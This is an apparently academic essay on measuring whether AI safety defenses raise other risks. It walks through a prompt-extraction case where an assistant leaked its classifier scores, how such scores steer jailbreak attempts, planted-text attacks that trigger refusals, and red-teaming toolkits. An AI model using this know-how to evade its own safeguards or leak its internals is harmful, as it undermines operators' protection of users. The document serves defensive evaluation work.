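A safeguard can also help an attacker through the information it returns, even if its code has no faults. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a customer's support assistant. The assistant refused to answer every direct question about itself, but when the testers asked for answers in a structured data format, it disclosed internal data, including the output of its safety classifier.

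Such output is useful to an attacker because it contains more information than a refusal. Suppose a filter blocks any message with a harm score above 0.80, and an attacker changes a few words in a message, lowering its score from 0.95 to 0.90. The filter blocks both versions, so only an attacker who sees the scores learns that the change helped and can continue in the same direction. Hiding the score would make attacks harder without preventing them, since Zhang and colleagues' attack on Llama Guard 3 also worked with queries alone.

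El Yadini demonstrates the leak but does not test whether it makes the classifier easier to evade. The published examples come from a simplified copy of the assistant, which used GPT-4.1-mini because the customer's model was unknown. El Yadini cautions that the copy does not reproduce the original success rates. The recommended fix is to filter the assistant's output, because an instruction that screens questions does not check the answers. Where the design allows it, developers could also withhold the classifier's output from the model that writes the replies, so that the model could not disclose it.

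The first 129 attempts all failed, and attempt 131, the second of a new type, succeeded. If the first 129 attempts had been independent, their failure would have supported a success rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but only for the types of attack that the testers had tried. A team that stopped after 100 attempts could have reported that nothing leaked, which would have been accurate but misleading.

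A refusal can also reveal something about the material a model has inspected. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that defenders treat guardrail reactions as a sign of vulnerable code. If a model declines to discuss code because the answer might help an attacker, the code may contain a flaw. CrowdStrike sells security products, including some for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing such problems.

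Attackers could read the same sign, since a refusal goes to whoever submitted the code. How much they would learn depends on how often the model also refuses to discuss sound code. Let v be the share of files with an exploitable flaw, r the refusal rate for those files, and f the refusal rate for the others. The share of refused files that really contain a flaw is

v · r / [v · r + (1 − v) · f].

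With invented values of v = 1%, r = 60% and f = 5%, the result is about 11%. An attacker with 1,000 files would have about 56 left to examine, including six of the ten with real flaws. If f were 30%, the share would fall to 2%, only slightly better than the 1% expected from choosing files at random. The higher value of f may be closer to some real models, because Campbell, Kale and colleagues found that words such as "exploit" make refusals of legitimate security work much more common.

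Defenders have an advantage with a company's private code, because outsiders cannot submit it unless they have stolen it. With open-source software, both sides can run the same test, and attackers may run it first if nobody maintains the project. A refusal that indicates a flaw is of little use to an attacker who has an unrestricted model that can find the flaw directly. It is more useful if only the best commercial models can find the flaw, because their refusals would then reveal part of what the guardrail was meant to withhold. A provider could hide this signal by refusing to analyze sound code as often as flawed code, but defenders would then lose help with code that has no flaw.

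## How to design an evaluation of a defense's side effects

To measure a defense's side effects, evaluators compare a system with and without the defense on several risks, including ones the defense's developers never meant to change. They have to choose the attacks, the judge, the number of prompts and the largest rise in risk they will tolerate. If they choose after seeing the results, they can justify almost any conclusion, so they should make most of these choices before the first test. As a running example, suppose an insurer's support assistant can look up customers' records, and the insurer wants to give the model extra safety training to stop jailbreaks.

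### Fix the system and the attacker

Evaluators should start by recording the exact version of the model, its instructions, tools, settings and safeguards. A hosted model can change during a test. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied several language models acting as judges of whether an agent's action may go ahead. For one judge, a version that Yang had not requested answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the switch was a version label saved with each call. If such a switch happened between the undefended test and the defended one, evaluators would attribute any resulting difference to the defense. They can guard against this by logging the version on every call and alternating between the defended and undefended systems.

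They also need to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that an attack success rate has no definite meaning without these. The insurer might assume the attacker is an outsider who knows about the safety training, has an ordinary customer account and can plant text in documents that the assistant reads.

The scoring rules have to cover every possible outcome. Yang's judges could refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it, and one judge referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as stopping the action. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven jailbreak defenses, and its automated judge declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge counted 167 of the 240 as successful attacks. Scoring all 240 as failed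 attacks would have lowered some measured success rates by up to nine percentage points. Without fixed rules for such cases, evaluators can mistake a change in scoring for a side effect of the defense.

### List the changes and predict which risks could rise

The next step is to list everything the defense changes: the model's parameters, its input text, the components around it, and what the system does after a refusal. An attack surface inventory covers any added components and helps identify attacks missing from existing collections. The insurer's list is short because safety training adds no components. A guard model would have added its input, logs, supplier and time limit to the list.

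For each change, evaluators write down which risks could rise and why. A model that refuses more readily may be easier to stop with planted text, and retraining could weaken whatever keeps the assistant from disclosing records. Published results help with these predictions but can mislead. Meng and colleagues found that fairness defenses mostly raised privacy risks, while privacy defenses had mixed effects on fairness, so the effect of one kind of defense on another risk does not imply the same effect in reverse. Writing predictions down also protects against hindsight, because when evaluators test many risks, one will usually show a sizable rise by chance, and somebody can nearly always explain it afterwards.

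### Choose a weak and a strong probe for each risk

A weak probe is a direct request for the forbidden outcome, and a strong probe is an attack. Evaluators need both because either can miss a change that the other detects, as happened with the Mistral and Gemma models in the privacy tests. The insurer could pair weak and strong probes in this way.

| Risk | Weak probe | Strong probe |
|---|---|---|
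| Jailbreaks | Harmful requests in plain words | A search for wording that gets an answer |
| Theft of records | Requests for another customer's details | Planted instructions to disclose those details |
| Triggered refusals | Ordinary questions on sensitive subjects | The same questions with a planted false warning |

A probe's strength depends on the defense. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's defenses, a filter that flags improbable text, blocked all 100 harmful requests that ended in a nonsensical string but none of the 100 written in fluent sentences. A strong probe should therefore include at least two quite different attacks. It should also succeed rarely enough on the undefended system that its success rate could rise when the defense is added.

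### Test the baseline, the defended system and a control

Evaluators then run the same probes on the undefended baseline, the defended system and a matched control. For the insurer, the control could be the same model after an equal amount of training on ordinary support conversations. For a safety prompt, it could be a neutral instruction of the same length, and for a filter, it could be a second filter that blocks the same share of requests at random.

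Running the baseline twice is worthwhile because the results can differ even when nothing has changed. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts with settings meant to remove randomness, and 6.3% of the responses still differed. When they gave their judge the same response again, the verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. They reduced this inconsistency in the judge by taking a majority vote over five judgments for each distinct response and reusing that verdict wherever the same text appeared.

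Agents with a memory need an extra precaution, since one test can affect the next. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a comparison of defenses against poisoned memories, gave each run its own storage and used the same model, questions and judge throughout.

### Let the attacker adapt and change goals

The hijacking tests at NIST showed that old attacks can understate how vulnerable a system is. Evaluators should therefore let attackers study the defense and adjust to it, but have them put the same effort into attacking the undefended system. Otherwise, evaluators can mistake the results of extra effort for a side effect of the defense.

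For example, in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the attacks on each defended model started from prompts that had already been through a full search on the undefended model, then continued searching. The attacks succeeded 75% of the time with a safety instruction in the prompt and 74% without it. As the researchers point out, this is no evidence that the instruction helps attackers. On another model, attacks also succeeded more often with a defense that takes a vote over altered copies of each prompt than without it. When the researchers ran the same prompts on both systems, they found that most of the apparent harm came from the prompts.

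Evaluators can check whether a defense creates a weakness by running every set of attacks on both the defended and undefended systems. If attacks tuned on the defended system also work better than the others on the undefended one, they are better attacks. If they work only on the defended system, the defense has probably created the weakness.

Evaluators must let attackers change goals, for example from jailbreaking an insurer's AI assistant to using it to steal records, and should score each goal separately.

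### Repeat the tests after a change

A result applies to one combination of model, defense and attacks. After an update, the tests that evaluators need to repeat depend on what the defense reads. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, three defenses that inspect only the prompt blocked the same share of attacks on both models. A classifier that reads the model's internal activity blocked none of the fluent attacks on one model and 49% on the other. An insurer that replaces its model can therefore reuse a prompt filter's block rates, but it has to remeasure everything that depends on the model. Adding a tool or data source also calls for new tests, because it may give attackers a new goal.

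### Set a margin before testing

A small test may be unable to detect a defense's side effect, yet researchers often conclude that there is none because they found no statistically significant increase. Suppose attackers steal a record in 10 of 200 attempts before the insurer's safety training and 14 of 200 after it. The rise from 5% to 7% is not significant (z ≈ 0.8), but the upper 95% confidence limit for the rise is 5.9 percentage points, so the risk may have more than doubled.

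A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, evaluators choose a margin Δ, the largest rise they will tolerate. They accept the result only if the upper confidence limit is below the margin:

(p₂ − p₁) + 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] < Δ,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the defense, and n is the number of prompts for each system. The factor 1.645 sets a one-sided 5% level, which means that a defense whose true effect equals the margin has only a 5% chance of passing.

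If the defense has no effect at all, the number of prompts that gives it an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ².

Evaluators need about 1,470 prompts for each system (6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0004) to rule out a rise of two percentage points from a baseline of 5%. In a test of this size, the defense passes only if the measured rise is about 0.6 points or less. A defense that truly raises the risk by one point would pass about a third of the time. Ruling out a rise half as large takes four times as many prompts.

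A defense can also pass despite a statistically significant rise. With 10,000 prompts for each system, a rise from 5% to 6% is significant (z ≈ 3.1), but its upper confidence limit of about 1.5 points is within a two-point margin. The margin should therefore reflect how much harm is tolerable, not how many prompts the evaluators can run.

One claim in Yang's study failed such a test. Yang wanted to know whether the rule filter and the judges make mistakes independently, and found no significant link between the filter's misses and those of any of the four judges. But Yang had also decided in advance to treat a link as negligible only if its odds ratio was between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means no link. When referrals to a person counted as stopping the action, none of the four confidence intervals fit inside that range, and one ran from 0.31 to 10.02. Yang withdrew the claim of independence.

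### Pairing, repeated tries and many tests

Evaluators can often manage with fewer prompts if they give both systems the same ones and compare the results prompt by prompt. Let b be the share of prompts on which an attack succeeds only with the defense, and c the share on which it succeeds only without it. The rise is b − c, and if the defense has no overall effect, the required number of prompts is about

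n = 6.18 × (b + c) / Δ².

If the outcome differs between the two systems on 4% of prompts, a two-point margin requires about 620 prompts instead of 1,470. The saving disappears if success on one system is independent of success on the other. At a 5% baseline, the outcome would then differ on 9.5% of prompts (b + c), and the formula gives 1,470 again.

Pairing also makes a real change easier to detect. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, 43 of 300 attempts succeeded only without the voting defense, and 15 succeeded only with it. The paired test gives z = (43 − 15)/√58 ≈ 3.7, while an unpaired test on the same data gives about 2.5.

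A test with no successful attacks can also be misleading. Kaur calculates that about 300 independent tries without a success rule out only success rates of 1% or more. At a rate just below 1%, a service that faces a million attempts a year would still have almost 10,000 successful attacks.

The attempts must also be independent, and repeated attempts at the same request are not. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked 100 requests three times each, and two runs on the undefended model agreed closely on which requests succeeded (a correlation of 0.62). At that correlation, 300 attempts are worth about 300/(1 + 2 × 0.62), or 134 independent ones, and zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.2%. Adding new requests is therefore usually more informative than repeating old ones. NIST's report AI 800-3 recommends generalized linear mixed models, which can account for differences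 in difficulty between questions.

When evaluators test many risks, some may appear to rise by chance. Holm's method, which Yang used, corrects for this. With six risks, evaluators compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.009 and 0.03, the first two rises are significant and the third is not. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/6, would keep only the first.

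Non-inferiority tests instead need more prompts when a defense must pass on all six risks. The chance of wrongly approving a defense does not grow with the number of tests, because a single failure is enough to reject it. But a harmless defense is likely to fail at least one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 26% chance of passing all six. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,800 prompts for each system and risk, up from 1,470.

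### Two rules for a verdict

Once evaluators know how each risk has changed, they still have to decide whether the defense is worth having. One approach is to add up the expected losses. If attackers make aᵢ attempts at goal i, each success costs Lᵢ, and the defense changes the success rate from sᵢ to sᵢ′, then

change in expected loss = Σ aᵢ · Lᵢ · (sᵢ′ − sᵢ).

Another rule is to compare only the worst route open to an attacker, which is the largest value of sᵢ · Lᵢ, before and after the defense. The two rules can lead to different conclusions, as with these invented figures for the insurer.

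| Attack | Attempts a month | Loss per success | Success before | Success after | Expected monthly loss before | Expected monthly loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 1,000 | 1 | 20% | 4% | 200 | 40 |
| Theft of records | 50 | 40 | 5% | 9% | 100 | 180 |
| Triggered refusal | 100 | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | | | | 300 | 240 |

The expected loss falls by a fifth, so the first rule favors the safety training. But the worst route is the theft of records, where the expected damage per attempt rises from 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 to 0.09 × 40 = 3.6, so the training fails the second rule.

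Expected loss is the better rule if attackers are numerous and have settled aims, and the operator can absorb the losses they cause. However, the result depends heavily on the assumed number of attempts. If only 17 of the 1,000 people attempting jailbreaks switched to stealing records, the benefit would disappear. The worst-route rule suits an operator who faces capable attackers with flexible goals, or who would be ruined by one successful attack. But it doesn't account for how often attacks happen, so an operator using it would reject a defense that prevented thousands of jailbreaks but made stealing records even slightly easier.

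The choice of rule also affects the margin. Given the other figures in the table, theft of records would have to rise by seven percentage points to cancel the savings from fewer jailbreaks, so a two-point margin is stricter than the expected-loss rule requires. The worst-route rule would allow no rise at all. The insurer's third option is to keep the training but stop the assistant from opening records until a customer has logged in. That could make theft harder than it was before the training.

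### Testing defenses in combination

Operators seldom use one defense alone, and two defenses can have side effects together that neither has separately. To find these, evaluators test four systems: one with no defense, one with defense A, one with defense B and one with both. The interaction is

interaction = r(AB) − r(A) − r(B) + r(none),

where r is the rate of the unwanted outcome. Suppose the insurer adds a guard model to the safety training. Planted text triggers no refusals without a defense, 10% with the training, 8% with the guard and 30% with both. The interaction is 30 − 10 − 8 + 0 = 12 percentage points, a rise that separate tests would miss. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many prompts for each system. Since there are also twice as many systems, the total is four times as large.

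The formula can hide an interaction when rates are already high. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often seven defenses, alone and together, made a model refuse 100 harmless requests. The full stack refused all 60 requests that at least one defense had refused alone, plus 23 that none had. But adding the separate increases to the model's own refusal rate of 8% predicts 94%, and the measured rate was 83%, which by itself would suggest that the defenses interfered with each other's refusals. Evaluators should therefore compare results prompt by prompt as well as by overall rate.

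The same study is the source of reports that stacked defenses fail together. Those reports go back to an earlier version of the paper, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, and the revised version gives them much less support. Joint failure matters because people often multiply error rates to estimate the protection from a stack. If two defenses miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

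p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Multiplication is correct only when ρ is zero. Yang found a clear departure from this with two judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Independent judges would both have missed 1.1%, but these two both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rule filter and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts. Yang's test included no attacker who adapts to the checks, so the filter might do much worse against somebody who knows its rules.

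Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks. An earlier version of their paper said the defenses failed on the same inputs, although each defense had faced different prompts. For each pair of defenses, the revision compares the overlap in their failures with the overlap between two separate runs of the attack on the undefended model. No pair's overlap was clearly larger. The defenses' failures were still not independent, but much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defense.

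The most useful result for evaluators is that, with the guard model excluded because it stopped nearly everything, combining the other six defenses helped less than half as much as separate tests had suggested. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time against the best single defense and 57% of the time against all six together, compared with the 47% estimated from the separate tests. Four pairs of defenses that the researchers also tested were no better than the stronger defense in each pair.

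Seven defenses can be combined in 128 ways, too many to test. A practical compromise is to test 16 systems: one with no defense, seven with a single defense, one with the full stack, and seven with the full stack minus one defense. Evaluators also have to check that every defense still works inside the stack. *The Price of Safety* reports a test in which four memory defenses were wrapped around each other, and one of them lost access to the stored memories and failed on every question. The problem was noticed because the program crashed, but a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

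### What official guidance covers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* already recommends parts of this procedure. It sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The institute also encourages developers to involve outside testers. However, the five steps don't include checking whether the safeguards make another risk worse.

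*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a January 2025 draft from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, comes closer to a comparison. It suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside a larger product, and giving red teams at least as much information as a real attacker would have. It also suggests considering a new round of red-teaming when developers add safeguards. But the draft covers only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, which excludes wrongful refusals and most leaks of personal data. Its red-teaming recommendations do not include a matched control. The "margin of safety" it proposes is a buffer between the estimated risk and the real one, not a limit on how much a defense may raise a particular risk.

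The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators use expected loss to reach a verdict. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a hypothetical developer argues that, with its safeguards, expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold. Red teamers record how many harmful requests they fulfill as they spend more time, and a model converts these results into an estimate of real-world risk. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, so developers can test components separately and combine the results. Combining results calls for caution, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's combined estimates were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to tell.

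Newer guidance fills only some of the gaps. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells organizations that train or test highly capable agents to validate and secure their monitors, which addresses weaknesses in the safeguard itself. However, its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves safeguard testing and red-teaming out of its best-practice document. GovAI, an independent research organization, recommends in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers report how often safeguards block harmless requests and assess each version of a product separately. Both steps would help reveal over-refusal, but not refusals that an attacker triggers.

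All of this guidance is voluntary, and some of it is still developing. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) describes work toward shared technical practices and says the institute does not intend to impose requirements on developers.

### Whether full testing costs too much

Developers can reasonably object that the complete procedure is too expensive. Testing nine risks with two probes on three systems, using 1,470 prompts for each combination, takes 79,380 attempts. The total number of prompts could be even higher, because a strong probe may try many versions of each request. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack ran for 30 rounds with 24 candidate prompts in each.

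The prediction step can considerably reduce the number of attempts needed. If evaluators expect three of the nine risks to rise, full tests of those three take 26,460 attempts. Screening the other six with the strong probe alone, using 300 prompts per risk on the baseline and 300 on the defended system, adds 3,600. The total is about 38% of what full tests of all nine would take. A screen of this size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, but would often miss a smaller one. Evaluators should not skip the screen, because predictions about side effects are still unreliable and the same defense can have opposite effects on different models.

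Attacks with smaller budgets can also help. Alotaibi and Ahmed also used a language model that rewrites its own attack prompts, with a thirtieth of the budget of their main search. It got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the main search. For a fixed budget, two different attacks may therefore reveal more than one very thorough attack.

Some tests of guard models need few resources because evaluators can reuse a saved set of actions. Yang collected three judges' verdicts on all 1,119 actions in 642 calls, including checks and retries, and ran the analysis on a laptop. An operator who is only choosing between two finished models can also skip the matched control.

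## What red-teaming toolkits test and what they leave out

Most evaluators start with a red-teaming toolkit, a software package that sends ready-made attacks to an AI system and scores the answers. Toolkits usually test one system at a time, so their results show how vulnerable a defended system is, but not how much of that vulnerability comes from the defense.

### How a scan works

garak, a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, has the typical parts. A "generator" connects it to the target, which can be a bare model or a complete application with guardrails. More than 190 "probes" send prompts designed to make the target fail, and "detectors" check each answer for the failure in question. By default, garak collects five answers to each prompt.

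The report that follows a scan is better than a bare attack success rate (ASR). According to garak's *Reporting*, it includes a 95% confidence interval for each ASR that rests on at least 30 results. It also gives hit@k, an estimate of how often at least one of k attempts at a prompt succeeds. If c of the n answers to a prompt are successes, then for that prompt

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

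where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. garak averages the result over all prompts. One success in five answers gives 20% for k = 1 and 100% for k = 5.

garak does make a comparison, but with other systems. It converts each pass rate (1 − ASR) into a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of a reference group. garak fills that group with recent models of various sizes, at most two from any one provider. Suppose the reference models pass 60% of a probe's tests on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a defense lowers a system's pass rate from 85% to 75%. The Z-score falls from 2.5 to 1.5. Both scores would probably put the system in the top 15%, which garak's scale treats as great, although its ASR has risen from 15% to 25%.

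### Where the undefended baseline has to enter

In the version of October 16, 2026, garak's command line accepts only one target per run. To measure a defense's effect, an evaluator therefore has to run the same scan twice, changing only whether the defense is present, and compare the two logs.

In December 2023, NVIDIA used garak to test its own guardrail software. *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* describes scans of one chatbot in four configurations: with no protection, with general instructions in the prompt, with added rules for refusing unwanted topics, and with added checks of inputs and outputs. The results give a protection rate for each category of vulnerability, so a reader can check whether any category gets worse as protections are added.

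This design has two weaknesses as a test for side effects. Each configuration keeps the protections of the previous one, so the scans can't show what the input and output checks do alone. A protection rate, like an ASR for jailbreaks, also can't detect triggered refusals.

*Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, from the makers of Promptfoo, another testing tool, recommends first running the test requests with no attack strategy. If many already count as successes, the requests or the scoring rule is at fault. This baseline leaves the defense in place, so it can't show whether the defense has side effects. Testing for those requires running the same attacks without the defense. Evaluators need both baselines, as they do when measuring triggered refusals.

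### What the toolkits provide

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source framework for security professionals. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, a scan combines a scenario (what to test), a target and a configuration. Two academic toolkits also include defenses. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 jailbreak attacks with 16 defenses, and *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines 19 attacks with 29 defenses and 19 judges.

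In the table, "script" means that the feature is not built in but users can add it with their own code, and a dash means unknown.

| Requirement | garak (October 2026) | PyRIT (2026) | AISafetyLab (February 2025) | TeleAI-Safety (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | Script | Script | Built in | Built in, but reported separately |
| Range of risks | Jailbreaks, data leaks, prompt injection, false statements and others | Harmful content, jailbreaks and others | Jailbreaks and over-refusal | Jailbreaks on 12 subjects |
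| Attacker-caused refusals | Script | Script | Script | Script |
| Attacks on the guard itself | Script | Can send prompts to one guard | Script | Script |
| Attacks that adjust to the target's answers | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Uncertainty | Interval for each rate | — | None in published results | Spread across judges |

All four toolkits are open source and users can extend them, so none of the entries is "cannot be done". For example, Microsoft's older documentation lists Prompt Shield, a Microsoft service that detects attacks in prompts, as a possible PyRIT target. An evaluator could use that connection to search for harmless text that the service wrongly blocks.

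The row on adjusting attacks makes the toolkits' coverage look better than it is. Many of these attacks use a language model to revise a prompt after each refusal, but they are not designed for a particular defense. If a filter votes over several altered copies of a prompt, an attacker who knows about the vote may do much better than these attacks.

In AISafetyLab's usage examples, one command attacks the model and saves the results, and another passes a finished attack text to the defended model. A user who follows both examples would finish the attack before adding the defense, and so would be measuring transfer attacks, which are developed without using the defended system's answers.

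Other widely used tools fit the table less well. Chen and colleagues describe HarmBench as having 18 attacks, its own judges and a standard set of requests, but no defenses. Its users can still compare a model with and without a defense by testing the two versions as separate models. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of prompt injection against agents, measures whether an agent finishes the user's task with and without an attack, so it can detect some failures that attackers cause. The coverage of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, depends on the tests and scoring its users choose.

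### Two toolkits, one model, different answers

AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety both tested their defenses on Vicuna 7B, an older chat model with weak safety training. Twelve of AISafetyLab's 13 attacks are also in TeleAI-Safety, so each toolkit's results can serve as a rough check on side effects found with the other.

In AISafetyLab's results, attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it in 20 of 208 combinations of attack and defense. Five of the 20 involved SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over altered copies of a prompt, although SmoothLLM lowered the average attack success rate from 61.2% to 43.5%. The largest rise came from ICD, which adds examples of safe behavior to the prompt and raised the success rate of a set of attacks called Jailbroken from 46% to 72%.

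These rises are weak evidence. The test used only 50 harmful requests, so the ICD result is a rise from 23 successful attacks to 36 (z ≈ 2.6). A Bonferroni correction for 208 comparisons would require a z of about 3.7. The published table gives only totals, so readers cannot run a paired test.

TeleAI-Safety's results don't confirm the two largest rises.

| Attack and defense | AISafetyLab, without → with | TeleAI-Safety, without → with |
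|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken, ICD | 46% → 72% | 12% → 3% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 64% → 82% | 74% → 37% |
| DeepInception, Prompt Guard | 70% → 0% | 68% → 37% |
| GPTFuzzer, Prompt Guard | 88% → 0% | 72% → 23% |

The toolkits also give conflicting results on how well defenses work. The Prompt Guard classifier stopped every attack in AISafetyLab but let many through in TeleAI-Safety. The two tests used different harmful requests and may have used different judges, attack settings and blocking thresholds. A developer who relied on either toolkit alone could draw the wrong conclusion about a defense, even on the same model.

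The TeleAI-Safety figures also need caution because its tables of defended rates have no undefended row, so the undefended rates above come from its separate comparison of models. Those undefended rates are averages over 19 judges, but Chen and colleagues do not state in their results which judge scored the defended runs. Matching the two sets gives 551 combinations, and the defended rate is never higher than the undefended one. For eight of the 19 attacks, the highest defended rate equals the undefended rate.

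That pattern is surprising, since some of the defenses barely help and chance alone should push a few rates above the baseline. Perhaps the test replayed only attacks that had succeeded without a defense. The rate could then fall or stay the same but never rise, so the toolkit could not detect a defense that makes the system easier to attack. Chen and colleagues do not describe such a step, so this is a guess. Evaluators can avoid the problem by running every attack against the defended system, including those that failed on the undefended one.

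### A library built for side effects

Outside chatbots, one toolkit, the Python library Amulet, was designed for this comparison. Waheed and colleagues built it and used it to test private training against backdoors. Before building it, they surveyed 11 existing machine-learning libraries for four properties: coverage of many risks, a consistent interface, ease of extension, and support for testing a defense against risks outside its purpose. None of the 11 had the last property, and none covered security, privacy and fairness together.

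Waheed and colleagues chose these criteria themselves, and their own library is the only one that meets all four. Some of the criteria are debatable. For example, they counted a library as easy to extend only if it had a guide for contributors. Their verdict on side effects means that a library has no built-in way to test for them, though a user may still be able to do so. They note that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of the 11, covers both security and some privacy risks. A user could defend a model with it and then run one of its privacy attacks on the result. The survey's narrower point still holds, because the user would have to design that comparison without help from the library.

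Amulet groups its code by risk. There are eight risks, including adversarial examples, poisoning, model theft and membership inference, and each can have three kinds of module:

- An attack carries out the risk, for example by training a copy of a model.
- A defense takes a model and returns a more protected one.
- A metric measures the result, such as how often the copy and the original agree.

Modules for different risks can be combined because nearly all attacks and defenses accept a model in the same format. Poisoning attacks are an exception, since they alter training data. To check whether adversarial training affects model theft, a researcher trains an ordinary model, passes it to the adversarial training module, runs the theft attack on the model that module returns, and evaluates the stolen copy with the metric. The researcher also runs the theft attack on the ordinary model to get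 an undefended baseline.

An automatic test rejects any new defense that lacks the standard command for its risk. This consistency made it fairly easy to add support for text data. Waheed and colleagues wrote three components (a text dataset format, a language-model wrapper, and a text attack with a matching defense) and reused the existing code for private training, which they had previously run only on images and tables.

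Amulet makes a side-effect test easy to run but does not ensure that the test is good. For example, its model-theft experiment with adversarial training had no copies of undefended models for comparison. The library includes seven defenses and eight risks, which give nearly 50 pairings of a defense with a risk it was not built for, and Waheed and colleagues tested four of them.

Amulet is also of limited use for current AI products. Five of its six datasets contain images or tables, and its only language model is the small Llama text classifier from the backdoor tests. It includes no chat assistants, agents or guardrails. Waheed and colleagues add that it cannot yet combine two defenses that both act during training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy. Only this last limit concerns how the software runs defenses, and the others are mostly missing modules that somebody could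 write.

### Why the gap persists

Toolkits take their attacks from published research on jailbreaks, which is why AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety overlap so much. They also take the attacker's goal from that research, which is to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Chen and colleagues built their 342 test requests from four earlier collections and kept only requests that well-aligned models consistently refuse. This filter makes sense for testing jailbreaks because it removes borderline requests, but it also removes every harmless one, so the collection can't be used to test whether an attacker can block legitimate users.

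Limited access is another obstacle, because a toolkit usually reaches a commercial model through a web service, with only a model name and a key, and cannot switch off the safety training or the provider's own filters. Chen and colleagues found that some attacks on closed models triggered the provider's content moderation, which lowered the measured attack success rate. Outside testers see only the combined result of the model and its defenses, and no toolkit can give them an undefended baseline unless the provider offers one.

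Testing for side effects also requires several kinds of judge. A test for leaks has to compare the answer with the real record, one for triggered refusals has to detect that a legitimate request went unanswered, and one for a stalled guard model has to measure response time. Most toolkit judges check only whether a response is harmful. AISafetyLab has seven judges of that kind and one for over-refusal.

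A common scoring rule in PyRIT suits only attackers who want harmful content. According to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, the framework can require both that the model did not refuse and that a judge found violent content. This keeps a refusal that mentions violence from counting as a successful attack, but it would also score an attack as failed when the attacker wanted the model to refuse and it did.

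Adding judges is hard because even judges of harmful content disagree. Chen and colleagues applied their 19 judges to the same answers from Vicuna under PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt. The ASRs ranged from 2% to 98%. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) measures how the ASR reported by garak changes when another judge replaces the original, and proposes an independent second check on each judge's decisions.

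### Scripting the missing steps

For many systems, an evaluator can do all this by writing a script for a flexible toolkit, without new software. Microsoft's PyRIT, for instance, accepts custom judges and stores every conversation and score in a database, where an evaluator can match results from two runs. In garak, testing the safety training in the earlier insurer example would take about five extra steps.

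1. Put the original model, the safety-trained model and the matched control behind three web addresses, with identical instructions and tools. garak can connect to any standard web interface.
2. Write one configuration file that fixes the probes, the detectors and the number of answers per prompt, and use it for all three scans.
3. Write a probe that replays saved prompts, so that each system also faces the adaptive attacks written for the others.
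4. Write a probe that asks harmless questions with and without a planted false warning, and a detector that counts a refusal as a successful attack.
5. Match the logs prompt by prompt, calculate a confidence interval for each change in ASR, and compare its upper limit with the margin chosen in advance.

The last step is necessary because garak's intervals each apply to a single scan, and comparing two intervals by eye can mislead. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of 400 prompts without the defense and on 15% of 400 with it. The two intervals, roughly 7.1–12.9% and 11.5–18.5%, overlap, so a reader might conclude that the defense had no effect. But a direct test of the difference gives z ≈ 2.1, which is significant at the 5% level.

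Evaluators should compute the confidence interval for the change by resampling whole prompts, not single answers. garak widens its intervals to account for detector errors when it has data on them. Otherwise it computes them as if the detector were perfect, so evaluators still have to check a sample by hand.

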